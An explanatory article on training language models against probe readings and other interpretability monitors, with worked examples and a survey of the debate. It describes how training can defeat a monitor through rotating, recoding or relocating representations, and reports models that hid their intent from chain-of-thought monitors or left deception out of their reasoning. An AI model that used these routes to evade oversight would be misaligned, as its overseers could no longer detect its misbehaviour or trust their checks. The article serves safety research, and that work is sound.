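# How training on probe readings changes the representations that probes read

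## What a probe reads, and how training can change it

A neural network processes its input in stages called layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. A language model has one such vector for every token (a word or a piece of one) at every layer, often with thousands of entries. A single entry rarely means much to people, but researchers can use the whole vector to identify properties such as the language of a text or whether a request is harmful. They usually do this with a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and returns a score for one property.

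Most probes are linear:

z(h) = w · h + b

Here h is the activation vector, w is a weight vector of the same length, and b is a single number. The dot product w · h grows as h extends further in the direction of w, and b sets where the boundary between "no" and "yes" lies. If z(h) is above zero, the probe's output is yes. To fit a probe, a researcher runs the network on labelled examples, stores the activations, and adjusts w and b, but not the network's own weights, until the scores separate the two classes.

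Probes are deliberately simple because a powerful classifier might work the property out for itself from raw material in the activations. Its success could then reflect the probe's learning capacity more than the network's, as Lee and Kondor (2026) point out in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*. Even modest probes can memorise. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites a 2020 result of Voita and Titov in which probes at one layer reached 97.5% accuracy on a real task and 91.9% on a control task with arbitrary labels. The tasks differed much more in the number of bits needed to transmit the labels with the probe's help, which was 85 kilobits for the real task and 470 for the control. More importantly here, the same paper notes that a good probe score shows that the property can be extracted from the activations, but not whether the network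 uses it.

### The observer effect as a comparison of two runs

As long as a probe only looks, its reading cannot alter what it reads. That changes once the reading enters training. The observer effect is the change in a representation that comes from using its reading in training, and it takes two runs to measure: train the same model twice, from the same starting weights and on the same data, once with the reading in use and once without. For any measurement m of the finished representation,

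observer effect = m(run with the reading) − m(run without it).

The subtraction is needed because representations change in any training run. This change, whatever its cause, is called drift. Suppose a frozen probe, which keeps its weights from before training, falls from 95% accuracy to 80% in the run with the reading and to 82% in the run without it. Drift then accounts for 13 of the 15 lost points, and the observer effect accounts for the other two.

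The shared starting point matters because two runs from different seeds can make a probe look broken even when nobody has trained against it. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters, each trained from a different random seed. McCann fitted a sparse autoencoder (a small network that rewrites activations as sums of learned features) to one copy and applied it to another, where it reconstructed the activations worse than a constant guess would have. Rotating the coordinates once, with a rotation estimated from a single batch of activations, brought the explained variance back to within 0.025 of its value on the original copy. McCann worked alone and on small models, and names models above ten billion parameters as the open test, but sharing the seed takes little effort whether or not the result holds there.

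How would a reading get into the network at all? Ordinary training computes the gradient of a loss, which gives for every weight the direction of change that would reduce the loss, and then takes a small step that way. If the loss L depends on a probe's score, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂h = (∂L/∂z) · w,

and from h the gradient flows on into every weight that helped to produce h. In other words, training pushes the activations along the probe's own direction. A stop-gradient cuts that path. It is an operation, sg, that passes its input through unchanged on the forward computation and has a derivative of zero on the backward one: sg(h) = h, and ∂sg(h)/∂h = 0. A probe that reads sg(h) can learn from its labels for as long as anyone likes, and the network receives nothing.

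Fatan Serj, Parraga and Otazu (2026), in *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy*, used this arrangement for an image network that learns by local rules, without labels or an error signal from the output. They trained a linear classifier alongside the network, behind a stop-gradient, for 300 passes through the data. This co-trained probe scored 80.1% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, and 47.6% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. They then discarded the probe, froze the network and trained a new classifier from random weights, which scored 79.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.3% on CIFAR-100.

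The match shows that the co-trained probe gained very little from being trained alongside the network. It does not prove that the probe left the network unchanged, since a fresh probe might read an altered network just as well. More direct evidence is that the gradient of the probe's loss with respect to the network's weights was zero throughout training in all 14 seeds. In a further set of runs, the researchers removed the barrier so that the classifier's gradient reached the network. Accuracy rose by 3.3 points to 83.4% on CIFAR-10 and by 4.2 points to 51.8% on CIFAR-100. These gains fit the definition of an observer effect, in this case one that made the property easier to read.

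A stop-gradient blocks only the gradient, though, so probe readings can still influence a system through its developers' choices. Fatan Serj and colleagues acknowledge that probe accuracy on validation data guided their choice of batch size, rule configurations and number of memory slots.

### Routes from a reading into training

That kind of leak is informal, but researchers also use probe readings in training deliberately. Their methods differ in what information the training algorithm receives.

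The mildest way to train on probe readings is data selection. A probe scores the training examples, someone removes the ones it flags, and training proceeds with its usual loss. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, applies this method to the open model OLMo 2 7B, which had learned during preference training to comply with certain harmful requests that it used to refuse. Goodfire used probes to find the examples responsible, and retraining without them significantly reduced the behaviour.

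A probe's score can also serve as a reward or a preference label. In reinforcement learning the model produces an output y to a prompt x, receives a number R, and in the basic method updates its weights θ in proportion to

R · ∇θ log π(y | x),

where π(y | x) is the probability the model gave to that output. If R comes from a probe, it enters as a bare number. No derivative runs through the probe. Goodfire's method RLFR, which the essay *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* discusses, uses probes this way. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, proposed two related methods, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses with one of each pair marked as better.

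Things become more forceful when the score goes into the loss with its gradient attached. A probe penalty has the form

L = L_task + λ · z(h),

where λ sets its strength, and its gradient with respect to h is simply λw. Every activation the penalty touches gets a push straight down the probe's direction. The essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* treats this as a separate case from a probe reward for just that reason: the gradient carries a strong signal about how to break the probe. The same machinery can also run the other way, with a loss that rewards the model for having states from which some chosen content can be read. That is a decodability objective.

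The remaining route, a localisation constraint, needs no score during training. It fixes in advance where in the network a capability should sit. In *Gradient Routing*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker describes adding extra dimensions to a language model's feed-forward layers and letting chosen training data update the network only through them. Whoever runs the model later can delete those dimensions in the hope of removing the capability too.

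### Why outputs do not fix a representation

Someone who has trained a model with any of these methods will want to know whether the probe still works. Comparing the model's outputs before and after training can't settle this, because the model's internals can change substantially even if it answers every question as it did before.

Take the activations h at some layer. Certain weight matrices write to h and others read from it. Now choose any invertible matrix A, multiply every matrix that writes by A, and multiply every matrix that reads by A⁻¹ on the other side:

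W_write → A · W_write, W_read → W_read · A⁻¹.

The activations become h′ = Ah. The next stage still receives W_read · A⁻¹ · A · h = W_read · h, so the model's outputs don't change. The old probe now computes w · Ah, which can differ arbitrarily from its original score, w · h. The property remains just as readable, because a new probe with weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw gives each input the score that the old probe gave it before the change. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same algebra for steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to activations to change behaviour. A steering vector v in one parameterisation becomes Av in another, with identical outputs.

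Real transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, restrict the choice of A somewhat because they normalise the residual stream, the running vector that all their blocks read from and write to. The common scheme RMSNorm divides this vector by its root-mean-square size, which rotations preserve but general invertible matrices do not. *QuaRot* (2024) shows that any orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) works, provided one first folds the normaliser's per-coordinate scaling into the neighbouring weights. *DOTResize* (2025) makes general invertible matrices work by splitting them into a rotation before the normaliser and a remainder after it. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which rules out most rotations, but *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains how to rewrite such models in an equivalent RMSNorm form.

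Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, tested a restricted set of coordinate changes on seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. He shuffled the coordinates of the residual stream, flipped signs where the normaliser allows it, and adjusted the weights to match. The raw output scores changed by at most 0.000128, which is rounding error. In a steering test under such changes, the effects stayed the same to within 0.0001, but none of the original top ten coordinates remained in the top ten. When he flipped signs in GPT-2, whose LayerNorm does not permit it, the output scores changed by 105.8. Many coordinate systems can therefore produce the same outputs, but the normaliser limits which ones. A statement such as "coordinate 17 carries this" depends on a labelling that the outputs do not determine.

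A change of basis moves information around without adding any. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, shows that outputs leave even the amount of information open. Write a network as f = c ∘ h, where h computes the representation and c, the head, turns it into a prediction. Append some extra quantity q(x) to the representation and let the head ignore it:

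h′(x) = (h(x), q(x)), c′(u, v) = c(u).

Every prediction stays the same, but a probe can now read q. Sevetlidis generalises this with a criterion that outputs determine a property of the representation exactly when the property is the same for every admissible pair (h, c) that produces those outputs. On STL-10, another set of pictures, he appended to the representation a learned code for the transformation that had altered each picture. A probe's accuracy at identifying the transformation rose from 57.32% to 70.34%, and no class predictions changed. The rise was built in, so the experiment illustrates the criterion more than it reveals anything new. His second experiment is closer to ordinary practice. He trained bird classifiers under different constraints and selected versions with similar accuracy and loss. With plain training, the classifier scored 87.7%, and a probe identified the picture's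 background, which is irrelevant to the species, 88.7% of the time. With a narrow bottleneck, the classifier scored 88.3% and the background probe 82.1%.

Lee and Kondor prove that if two models give identical scores through a linear final readout, their last-layer activations must be related by an invertible linear map, plus a shift if the readout has biases. This doesn't contradict Sevetlidis's result, because the theorem assumes that the readout ignores no direction of the activations, and Sevetlidis appends a coordinate that the readout ignores. The theorem also covers only the last layer. Activations in earlier layers can be rearranged in more complicated ways, because the non-linear layers that follow can undo the changes.

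Because of this freedom, a probe's effect on the representation also depends on how training uses the probe. If the weights move along a path on which no output probability changes, such as a gradual rotation of the basis, log π stays constant. The update R · ∇θ log π therefore has no component along that path, even when R comes from a probe. The same holds for data selection and preference labels, whose losses depend only on outputs. A probe penalty generally does have a component along the path, because rotating h changes w · h. The component is exactly zero for the output-based methods only under plain gradient steps. These methods can also still change the representation, because updates that change the outputs go through the same weights and so change the activations too.

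### A worked example

Suppose the activations have two coordinates and there are four inputs. The two positives are at (2, 1) and (2, −1), and the two negatives are at (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). A probe with w = (1, 0) and b = 0 reads the first coordinate and classifies all four correctly. Suppose we freeze this probe, and training then changes the activations in one of several ways. The AUROC in the table is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive above a random negative, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The last two columns are for new probes fitted after the change.

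| Change | Positives now at | Negatives now at | Frozen probe: accuracy, AUROC | Fresh linear probe: AUROC | Fresh quadratic probe: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1), (2, −1) | (−2, 1), (−2, −1) | 100%, 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Translation by (−3, 0) | (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | (−5, 1), (−5, −1) | 50%, 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Rotation by 90° | (−1, 2), (1, 2) | (−1, −2), (1, −2) | 50%, 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
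| Non-linear recoding | (2, 1), (−2, −1) | (−2, 1), (2, −1) | 50%, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Removal | (0, 1), (0, −1) | (0, 1), (0, −1) | 50%, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

After the translation every score is negative, so the frozen probe misses both positives. It still ranks the examples perfectly, because the positives score −1 and the negatives −5, and moving the threshold to −3 would fix it. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* reports this kind of movement in language models, whose activations crossed a frozen probe's boundary while the harmful feature stayed linearly encoded. If training moves only the positives, the ranking can fail too. A shift of −5 puts them at −3, below the negatives at −2. The frozen probe's AUROC is then zero, although a fresh probe still separates the classes without error.

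The rotation sends each point (x, y) to (−y, x). The class now lies along the second coordinate, which the frozen probe does not read. Changing its threshold does not help, but a fresh linear probe with w = (0, 1) scores perfectly. This follows from the change-of-basis argument, which applies to any invertible linear map or shift.

The recoding replaces (x, y) with (xy, y). The two positives now sit at opposite corners of a rectangle, with the two negatives at the other corners. No straight line classifies more than three of the four points correctly, and every linear direction has an AUROC of 0.5. The information is still there, because the product of the two new coordinates is 2 for both positives and −2 for both negatives. A quadratic probe can compute that product. Lee and Kondor found a less artificial case, an agreement task across tokens, where probes of this product type beat linear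 ones by 16.8 to 20.0 points of AUROC on Pythia models. A fresh linear probe that performs at chance is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost information.

Removal sets the first coordinate to zero, so the two classes coincide and no classifier, however powerful, can tell them apart from these activations. Researchers deliberately do something similar to test whether a network uses a property. They fit a linear probe, project its direction out of the activations, repeat, and then check whether the network's behaviour changes. This procedure removes only what linear probes can find, so on the recoded points it would remove nothing and leave the class fully recoverable.

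Relocation has no row of its own because it can look exactly like removal where the probe sits. Suppose the network drops the class from these two coordinates and carries it in a third, or in the activations of another token. Every probe on the original pair then scores at chance, whether frozen or fresh, linear or quadratic, while a probe on the new site scores 1.0. Relocation to a later layer is different, because a later layer can only compute from what earlier layers pass on. If the class reappears at layer 20, the activations at layer 10, across all tokens, must have held it in some form, and training has moved the point at which it becomes easy to read. Distinguishing relocation from true removal takes probes at more than one layer and of more than one kind, and even then a null result covers only the sites and probe types tested.

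## Three views on using probe readings in training

Anyone who trains on one reading of a network has to check the result with another, and researchers disagree about how many other readings can still be trusted after training. Some want to keep every reading of a model's internals out of training. Others think that whether to use a reading depends on which one it is, how it enters training and what it targets. A third group would rather train networks to be readable by people. Much of this debate began with monitors that read a chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and not every point applies to probes.

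### Keep readings out of training

In March 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stated the strict position as a rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. A model produces an output X by some method M, and people analyse M with some technique T. Developers may train on X, but never on M or T. His reason is that people use T to find out whether a model is misbehaving. Training on T favours any change that makes T's reading look good, whether the model stops misbehaving or misbehaves in a way that T can't detect.

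Zvi quotes an earlier version of the argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that optimising against a detector of bad thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Most of the later disagreement is about how large each effect is.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, describes the worry as one about a test set, and Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* uses the same comparison. A test set is data that developers keep out of training so that they can measure the finished model on it. If the model trains on the test questions, a high score no longer means much. Suppose a detector passes every sound model and fails three bad models in four. By Bayes' rule,

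odds(sound | pass) = odds(sound) × P(pass | sound) / P(pass | bad),

and the ratio at the end is 1/0.25 = 4, so a pass makes the odds of soundness four times better. If developers now train against the detector until every model passes, both probabilities are 1, and a pass leaves the odds where they were. The models may have improved, but nobody can find that out from this detector.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an April 2026 post that collects arguments from all sides, quotes Bronson Schoen on why developers should treat activations differently from outputs, which they already train on. He argues that if training on behaviour has made behaviour unreliable as evidence, an investigator can move back along the causal chain to the chain of thought, and then to the activations, but there is nothing further back to read. The post also describes the position of John Wentworth, who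 is stricter than Zvi and objects even to training on outputs. He thinks that reinforcement learning from human ratings rewards bad behaviour that looks good, and that the remaining problems are the ones people find hardest to notice.

Zvi was responding to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, which reported that penalising bad thoughts in the chain of thought left most misbehaviour in place and made models hide their intent. He argues that this happens because training reaches some policies sooner than others. A model starts out misbehaving openly, behaves well after a little training pressure, and after a lot more misbehaves in ways the monitor misses. A developer who checks while the model is behaving well would see a real improvement and might reasonably decide to continue. For probes the order could be less favourable, since a small rotation of the activations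 may be easier to reach than either change in behaviour.

The rule covers more than rewards and penalties, because Zvi thinks pressure builds up whenever information from a monitor affects the monitored model or any other. He repeats a joke by the researcher known as davidad, whose point is that putting the chain of thought behind a stop-gradient still leaves it under selection pressure. The rule would also cover Goodfire's use of probes to filter training data, and Fatan Serj and colleagues' use of probe accuracy to help choose a batch size. OpenAI's researchers said that repairing training environments after a monitor flags them might have the same effect, though they had found no evidence of it. Zvi also doesn't expect refitting the monitor as the model changes to help. When Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, applied the lesson to static monitors, Zvi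 replied that a dynamic one should have essentially the same effect.

Obeying the rule wouldn't guarantee a working detector. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic warned in the same discussion that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could leave its deception out of the chain of thought even if no one had trained on it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposes a narrower rule, which *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* adopts as its red line. Under this rule, developers may train on some measures of alignment (whether a model's aims match the ones its developers intended), but they must keep at least one measure out of training and must not train on anything remotely similar to it. He values such a measure mainly because researchers can use it to study how a training environment and a written set of rules shape what a model actually thinks.

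The phrase "remotely similar" in Kokotajlo's rule is hard to apply. Two detectors can be similar because training that degrades one also degrades the other, or because they share blind spots. A held-out probe that reads the next layer and was trained on the same examples might be similar in both ways, in which case its clean score would be poor evidence. Kokotajlo's rule permits much that Zvi's forbids, but anyone who follows it needs to know how the failures of different detectors correlate.

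### Discarding models instead of training them

A developer who never trains on a detector can still use it to reject finished models. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises Matt MacDermott's argument that this is a much better use for it. In his example, 10% of candidate models are sound, and the detector is right about 90% of the sound ones and 90% of the bad ones. Every bad model that fails has a close neighbour, in the space of possible weights, that is equally bad and passes. MacDermott expects that penalising models in training when they fail would move the bad ones to those neighbours, leaving the share of sound models at 10%. If the developer instead discards the models that fail and trains new ones from scratch, then out of 1,000 candidates, 90 of the 100 sound ones and 90 of the 900 bad ones pass, so half of the models that pass are sound. The developer needs between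 five and six training runs for each model that passes.

The choice is closer when most candidates are sound to begin with. Suppose that 60% are sound, 30% are bad and caught, and 10% are bad and missed. Discarding the caught ones leaves 70 of every hundred models, and 10 of those are bad:

0.10 / (1 − 0.30) = 14.3%.

Training on the detector wins only if it leaves fewer than 14.3% bad. Let s be the share of the caught models that training makes sound, and assume that the others stay bad but now pass, and that training changes nothing about the remaining 70%. The bad share is then

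0.10 + 0.30 × (1 − s).

If training fixes none of the caught models, 40% of the models in use are bad. That falls to 25% if it fixes half of them and 10% if it fixes all of them. Training breaks even with discarding at s = 6/7, or about 86%, because a developer who discards a caught model and draws again until one passes gets a sound model six times in seven.

The same result follows from the odds. This detector passes every sound model and catches three in four bad ones, so a pass multiplies the initial odds of 1.5 to 1 that a model is sound by four. If training makes the detector useless, it is a net gain only if it multiplies those odds by more than four. In MacDermott's example, a pass multiplies the odds by nine, so training would have to multiply them by more than nine.

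Discarding also assumes that fresh draws are independent. Suppose instead that 60% of training recipes always produce sound models and the other 40% always produce bad ones, and that the detector has a three in four chance of catching each bad model. A developer who keeps rerunning a bad recipe will get a model past the detector after four attempts on average, and it will be bad. Overall, 40% of accepted models will be bad, the same share as without the detector. The share returns to 14.3% only if the developer abandons a recipe when it fails. Real training runs at one company are probably somewhere between independent draws and repeats of the same recipe, since the same people choose the data and methods for all of them.

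The cost of repeated runs also matters. In the 60–30–10 case, it takes 1.43 runs on average to get a passing model, which is cheap for small models but very expensive for the largest. A developer who can afford only one run has to choose between training on the detector and risking having nothing to release.

### It depends on what is easier to change

Nanda thinks researchers should find out whether training on a probe can fix 86% of the models it catches. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, from February 2026, he argues that all training optimises some measurable stand-in for what developers want, such as a human rating of an answer. He sees no fundamental reason to allow training on outputs but forbid training on internals. Some aims may be much easier to specify using internals, such as getting a model to do the right thing for the right reasons rather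 than only because it knows it is in training.

He also doubts that there is much of a test set to protect yet. He knows of no lie detector he would trust, and he regards the interpretability checks in Anthropic's published model reports as experimental. He doesn't expect leading laboratories to adopt these methods soon, because their training systems are complicated and expensive to break. One person who replied to his essay estimated that the engineering work would take a few days.

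Schoen objects to where the burden of proof falls. He expects AI companies to adopt any useful method unless somebody has already shown that it hides bad behaviour, and to do so without a held-out detector they have reason to trust. Nanda answers that "held-out detector" covers many tools. Non-linear probes may still work if linear ones break, and if all probes break, researchers might turn to activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Training against a probe for one concept might also leave probes for other concepts unaffected. Nanda says these are all guesses, and he wants experiments to replace them.

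His main guess is that gradient descent generally changes first whatever is easiest to change. If a model can do well on its task only by defeating the intervention, the intervention has to be extremely robust. If the model has another way to do well, the intervention only has to be harder to defeat than that other way is to learn. The damage then depends on how much easier it is to change the reading than the behaviour.

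A small calculation makes this more precise for a probe penalty. Let the score z depend on two weights: a, which controls the behaviour, and r, which controls only how the behaviour shows up in the activations. Real networks don't divide so neatly. One plain gradient step on λz, with step size η, changes a by −ηλ · ∂z/∂a and r by −ηλ · ∂z/∂r. The score falls by

ηλ · [(∂z/∂a)² + (∂z/∂r)²],

and the part of the fall that comes from r, with no change in behaviour, is

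(∂z/∂r)² / [(∂z/∂a)² + (∂z/∂r)²].

If the score is three times as sensitive to r as to a, 90% of the apparent improvement comes from r. The ratio of spoiled reading (from r) to improved behaviour (from a) grows with the square of the ratio of the two sensitivities, so a modestly higher sensitivity to r is enough to ruin the result.

The problem is worse if the unwanted behaviour helps with the task, so that raising a lowers the task loss at a rate t. The total gradient on a is then λ · ∂z/∂a − t. As long as t is larger than the first term, training strengthens the behaviour despite the penalty, and the score can fall only through r. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* discusses work by Kaufmann and colleagues, who found a similar pattern in chains of thought. Rewards on the reasoning reduced what monitors could learn from it when those rewards conflicted with rewards on the output.

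Defenders of probe rewards think selection changes the ratio in their favour, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen variation that a model already produces. Suppose a model gives 32 answers, 16 of them bad, and an accurate probe flags 15 of the bad ones. Training then reinforces the 16 good answers and the one bad answer that the probe missed, so most of the pressure goes into changing behaviour. But if the missed kind of answer scores higher on the task, its share grows. With a 50% advantage per round, it would overtake the good kind in seven rounds, which is roughly the late failure that Zvi predicts. An accurate probe therefore delays the failure, and the length of the delay depends on how much more reward the unwanted behaviour gets. The argument also assumes that the model isn't working out how to fool the probe.

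*The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* (July 2026) notes that a probe reward sends no gradient through the probe, and adds that training must be able to easily find an honest way to earn the reward. For example, a model that often states false facts can learn to say that it doesn't know. The essay argues for probes over chain-of-thought monitors as training signals, partly because probes are easier to hold out. Researchers can fit a probe on other data or at another layer, or fit a new one after training, but no reader of the chain of thought will notice a computation that has moved into the activations. Human auditors also already read chains of thought directly, so training on them puts an existing auditing method at risk.

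Nanda worries more about refitting a probe every hundred steps than about training against a frozen one, although he suspects that refitting makes the method more effective. The previous section's worked example helps to explain how these could both be true. A translation or rotation of the activations defeats a frozen probe but not one that is refitted to follow them, so refitting removes the easiest ways for the score to fall without a change in behaviour. The score can then fall only through a real change in behaviour, a non-linear recoding, or a move to somewhere the probe doesn't read. If recoding is the easiest of these, the finished model will also defeat fresh linear probes, whereas a fresh probe may work well after training against a frozen one.

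A commenter on Steven Byrnes's contribution to the debate proposes going further and letting the gradient flow through the fitting of the probe. The fitted probe would be a function of the current activations, so the training signal would include how the probe changes when they change. The commenter concedes that a model could still evade the probe by encoding the property purely non-linearly, but doubts that training would usually produce such a code, because little gradient would push towards it. Nanda's general objection to refitting, that it puts far more pressure on whether the property can be probed at all, also applies here.

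The aim of the training also matters to Nanda. He would worry little about a probe that helps a model write tidier code or adapt to a user's language. He would worry more about one that targets reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task as intended), because training on it might make deception in general harder to detect. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* makes a related distinction among responses to a detection. Developers can repair the environment that allowed the misbehaviour, drop the flagged examples, train on a general principle that the examples violate, or penalise the examples directly. According to the post, the direct penalty is likely to carry the greatest risk of teaching misbehaviour that is harder to detect.

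Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (February 2026) agrees completely with Yudkowsky and Zvi, who take the strict view, in opposing straightforward training of language models on interpretability. He allows one exception, for tools so robust that no problematic thoughts could escape detection, but he considers such tools a long shot. He defends a different design, taken from the human brain.

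People feel compassion for a friend who is suffering far away. They can't see or hear the friend, so whatever produces the feeling must respond to a belief. Byrnes concludes that the brain's reward system reads the activations of a learned world model, which makes it a case of training on internals. To explain how this can work, he uses a simplified picture in which the brain stores beliefs and desires separately. Beliefs form a vector b, and desires act as a set of weights v that give each plan a value v · b. Prediction errors update the beliefs, while rewards update the desires. A reading of b can change the reward, and the reward can change v, but no gradient flows from the reward back into b. This resembles a stop-gradient, except that the reading still shapes what the system pursues.

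On 13 February Byrnes added a correction. Suppose one deceptive plan sets off the detector and another doesn't. Nothing in the design would create the second plan, but if it occurs by chance, the reward will make it more frequent. A plan that only partly avoids the detector might also earn some reward, and learning could continue from there. He also accepts that the mechanism is not very robust in people, who learn to direct their attention away from whatever would set off an uncomfortable social reaction, even though they understand the situation perfectly well. He still prefers this design to the usual one for language models, because the reward can't directly change the beliefs that the detector reads.

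Language models have no such division between beliefs and desires, which he calls a huge difference from brains. A comment on his post suggests building a network with one, so that probe readings stay valid during training. Training could use gradient routing to apply gradients from probe-based rewards only to the parameters responsible for desires. The commenter doesn't know whether such parameters exist, or whether developers could create them without making the model worse.

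### Shape the model so that it can be read

Goodfire has the most ambitious version of that idea, which it calls intentional design. Developers today train a model, evaluate it, adjust the data or the objective, and train again. Goodfire wants to use interpretability to see what the model would learn from each piece of data, and then to control which of those things it does learn.

The company's example is a set of worked arithmetic problems in the speech of a pirate. Ordinary training on such text improves the model's arithmetic and also makes it talk like a pirate. To separate the two, Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder, which assigns each learned feature k a direction d_k and a strength f_k(t) at every token t. If g_t is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at that token, the feature's score is

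s_k = average over t of f_k(t) · (d_k · g_t).

A score far from zero marks a feature that training on the text would strengthen or weaken. Because the features are described in ordinary language, a person could ask the model to stop talking like a pirate, and software could change the training update to match. Goodfire also imagines a language model with a written constitution doing this for every training example.

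Goodfire says that the obvious way to carry out the request, removing the pirate direction from the gradient, fails because fitting the data still requires pirate speech and the model eventually finds another way to produce it. In a simplified example, let the output be y = h₁ + 0.1h₂, and suppose that fitting the data requires y to rise by 1 and that training can adjust the two activations directly. Gradient descent mostly raises h₁. If a developer removes the h₁ component of every update, training can change only h₂. Each step raises y by about a hundredth as much as before, but the steps continue until h₂ has risen by 10 and y has risen by 1. The model then produces the output that the developer was trying to prevent, while a probe on h₁ shows no change.

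This is why Goodfire has a principle of not fighting gradient descent. Opposing something that the data reward creates pressure for the model to get around the intervention, so an intervention should leave the model another way to do well. Goodfire says it has algorithms that can do this, but the essay doesn't explain them in detail. It lists gradient routing and concept ablation fine-tuning, a method that removes chosen concepts from the activations during training, among its inspirations. It says its methods so far shape fairly simple behaviours and rewire small circuits.

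Critics reply that choosing among the components of an update helps only if people can interpret all of them. Otherwise, the training pressure shifts to the components that nobody understands. Goodfire acknowledges part of this problem. It says current tools depend heavily on linear decompositions, and it expects the meaning of a model's components to drift during training, which would leave its tools out of date.

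For the test-set problem, Goodfire proposes using one set of tools to train and another to test. The training tools run on every step, so they need to take little compute, and sparse autoencoders might be suitable. The test happens once before release, so it can use slower tools, such as activation oracles or AI agents that investigate a model at length. This proposal is close to Kokotajlo's rule and has the same problem, which is that the two sets of tools may be too similar. Goodfire itself points out that the sets can differ only so much if every tool relies on the same assumption about how networks store information. It expects the more flexible tools to give the more meaningful test. It also reports that simple modifications to training on probes, such as a reward from a probe on a frozen copy of the model, have held up in its own experiments, though the essay includes no results from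 outside groups to support this.

Another way to avoid a conflict between training and the probe is to use a decodability objective, which rewards representations that a decoder can read. A rotation that makes the representations harder for a frozen decoder to read raises the loss, so training has no incentive to make it.

A second comment on Byrnes's post describes a method whose result people can read. An automated process rewrites a model's prompt, rather than changing its weights, until the model performs well. The instructions have to be clear enough for the model to follow, and as long as they stay in plain English, people can follow them too. Developers then read the prompt and accept it, edit it or start again. Nobody scores the prompt for good intentions along the way, so the optimization doesn't reward hiding anything. The commenter doubts that this will last once models become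 much more capable.

Localisation constraints go further still. They use no score during training, so there is no reading for training to defeat.

Zvi's rule would forbid much of this as training on M. His main reason applies less clearly here, since an objective that rewards readability doesn't reward hiding. The test-set argument still applies in full. If developers train a model until a decoder produces satisfactory text, they should expect satisfactory text from that decoder whatever the rest of the network is doing.

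### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement comes down to a few questions that experiments can answer.

1. Do representations drift anyway? Keeping a reading out of training protects the probe only if ordinary training would have left the probe in working order. If frozen probes go stale in runs where nobody used them, developers need fresh ones regardless, and Zvi's rule protects less than it seems to.

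2. Does the behaviour change, or only the activations? In the 60–30–10 example, training on the detector has to make at least six in seven of the caught models sound. To find out whether it does, researchers need a measure of behaviour that doesn't depend on the probe, and fresh probes to show where the property went.

3. Is a probe reward safer than a probe penalty? Nanda worries less when no gradient passes through the probe. The opposite guess also has defenders. They expect a penalty to break one particular probe, while reinforcement learning teaches the model a more general way of thinking that many probes miss.

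4. Are readable states faithful? The OpenAI paper that Zvi reviews calls reasoning faithful to a behaviour if it contains all the information relevant to predicting that behaviour. A decodability objective could instead produce a readable copy that the rest of the network ignores, like the extra coordinate that Sevetlidis appended to a representation without changing a single prediction.

5. Does a localised capability stay put? Deleting the chosen parameters removes a capability only if training built it nowhere else. In the toy case with y = h₁ + 0.1h₂, blocking the preferred coordinate slowed learning about a hundredfold and didn't stop it, so a localisation constraint has to remove the incentive to learn the capability elsewhere, or else training has to end before the slower route succeeds.

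## How far representations move when no probe is used in training

Ordinary fine-tuning often degrades a frozen probe. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and froze them. Duan then changed the models in ways that companies routinely update deployed models, without using probe scores in training, and scored the same test prompts again.

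The probes read four properties from the last token of a prompt: whether it is harmful, whether it contains personal information, whether the stakes are high, and whether a dangerous-looking request is really dangerous. Duan tested six layers, twelve kinds of update and five probes per setting, which gave 2,520 usable before-and-after comparisons.

Quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, had little effect on the probes. The median AUROC fell by 0.002 to 0.006, and no probe ended below 0.70. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weight matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, lowered AUROC much more. The median drop was only 0.037, but 43% of the probes lost at least 0.05 and about one in seven ended below 0.70. When Duan applied the same kind of fine-tuning to a quantised model, 54% lost at least 0.05.

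If a frozen probe loses 0.05 after LoRA training, a study with no control run can't attribute the loss to training on the probe, because more than two in five of Duan's probes lost that much when they weren't used in training.

How often probes degraded also depended on the property they read. Across all updates, 57% of the personal-information probes lost at least 0.05, compared with 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high stakes and 8% for really dangerous requests. The 8% is surprising because some of the fine-tuning data directly trained the models' refusals. It suggests that training a behaviour doesn't necessarily degrade a probe that reads something closely related.

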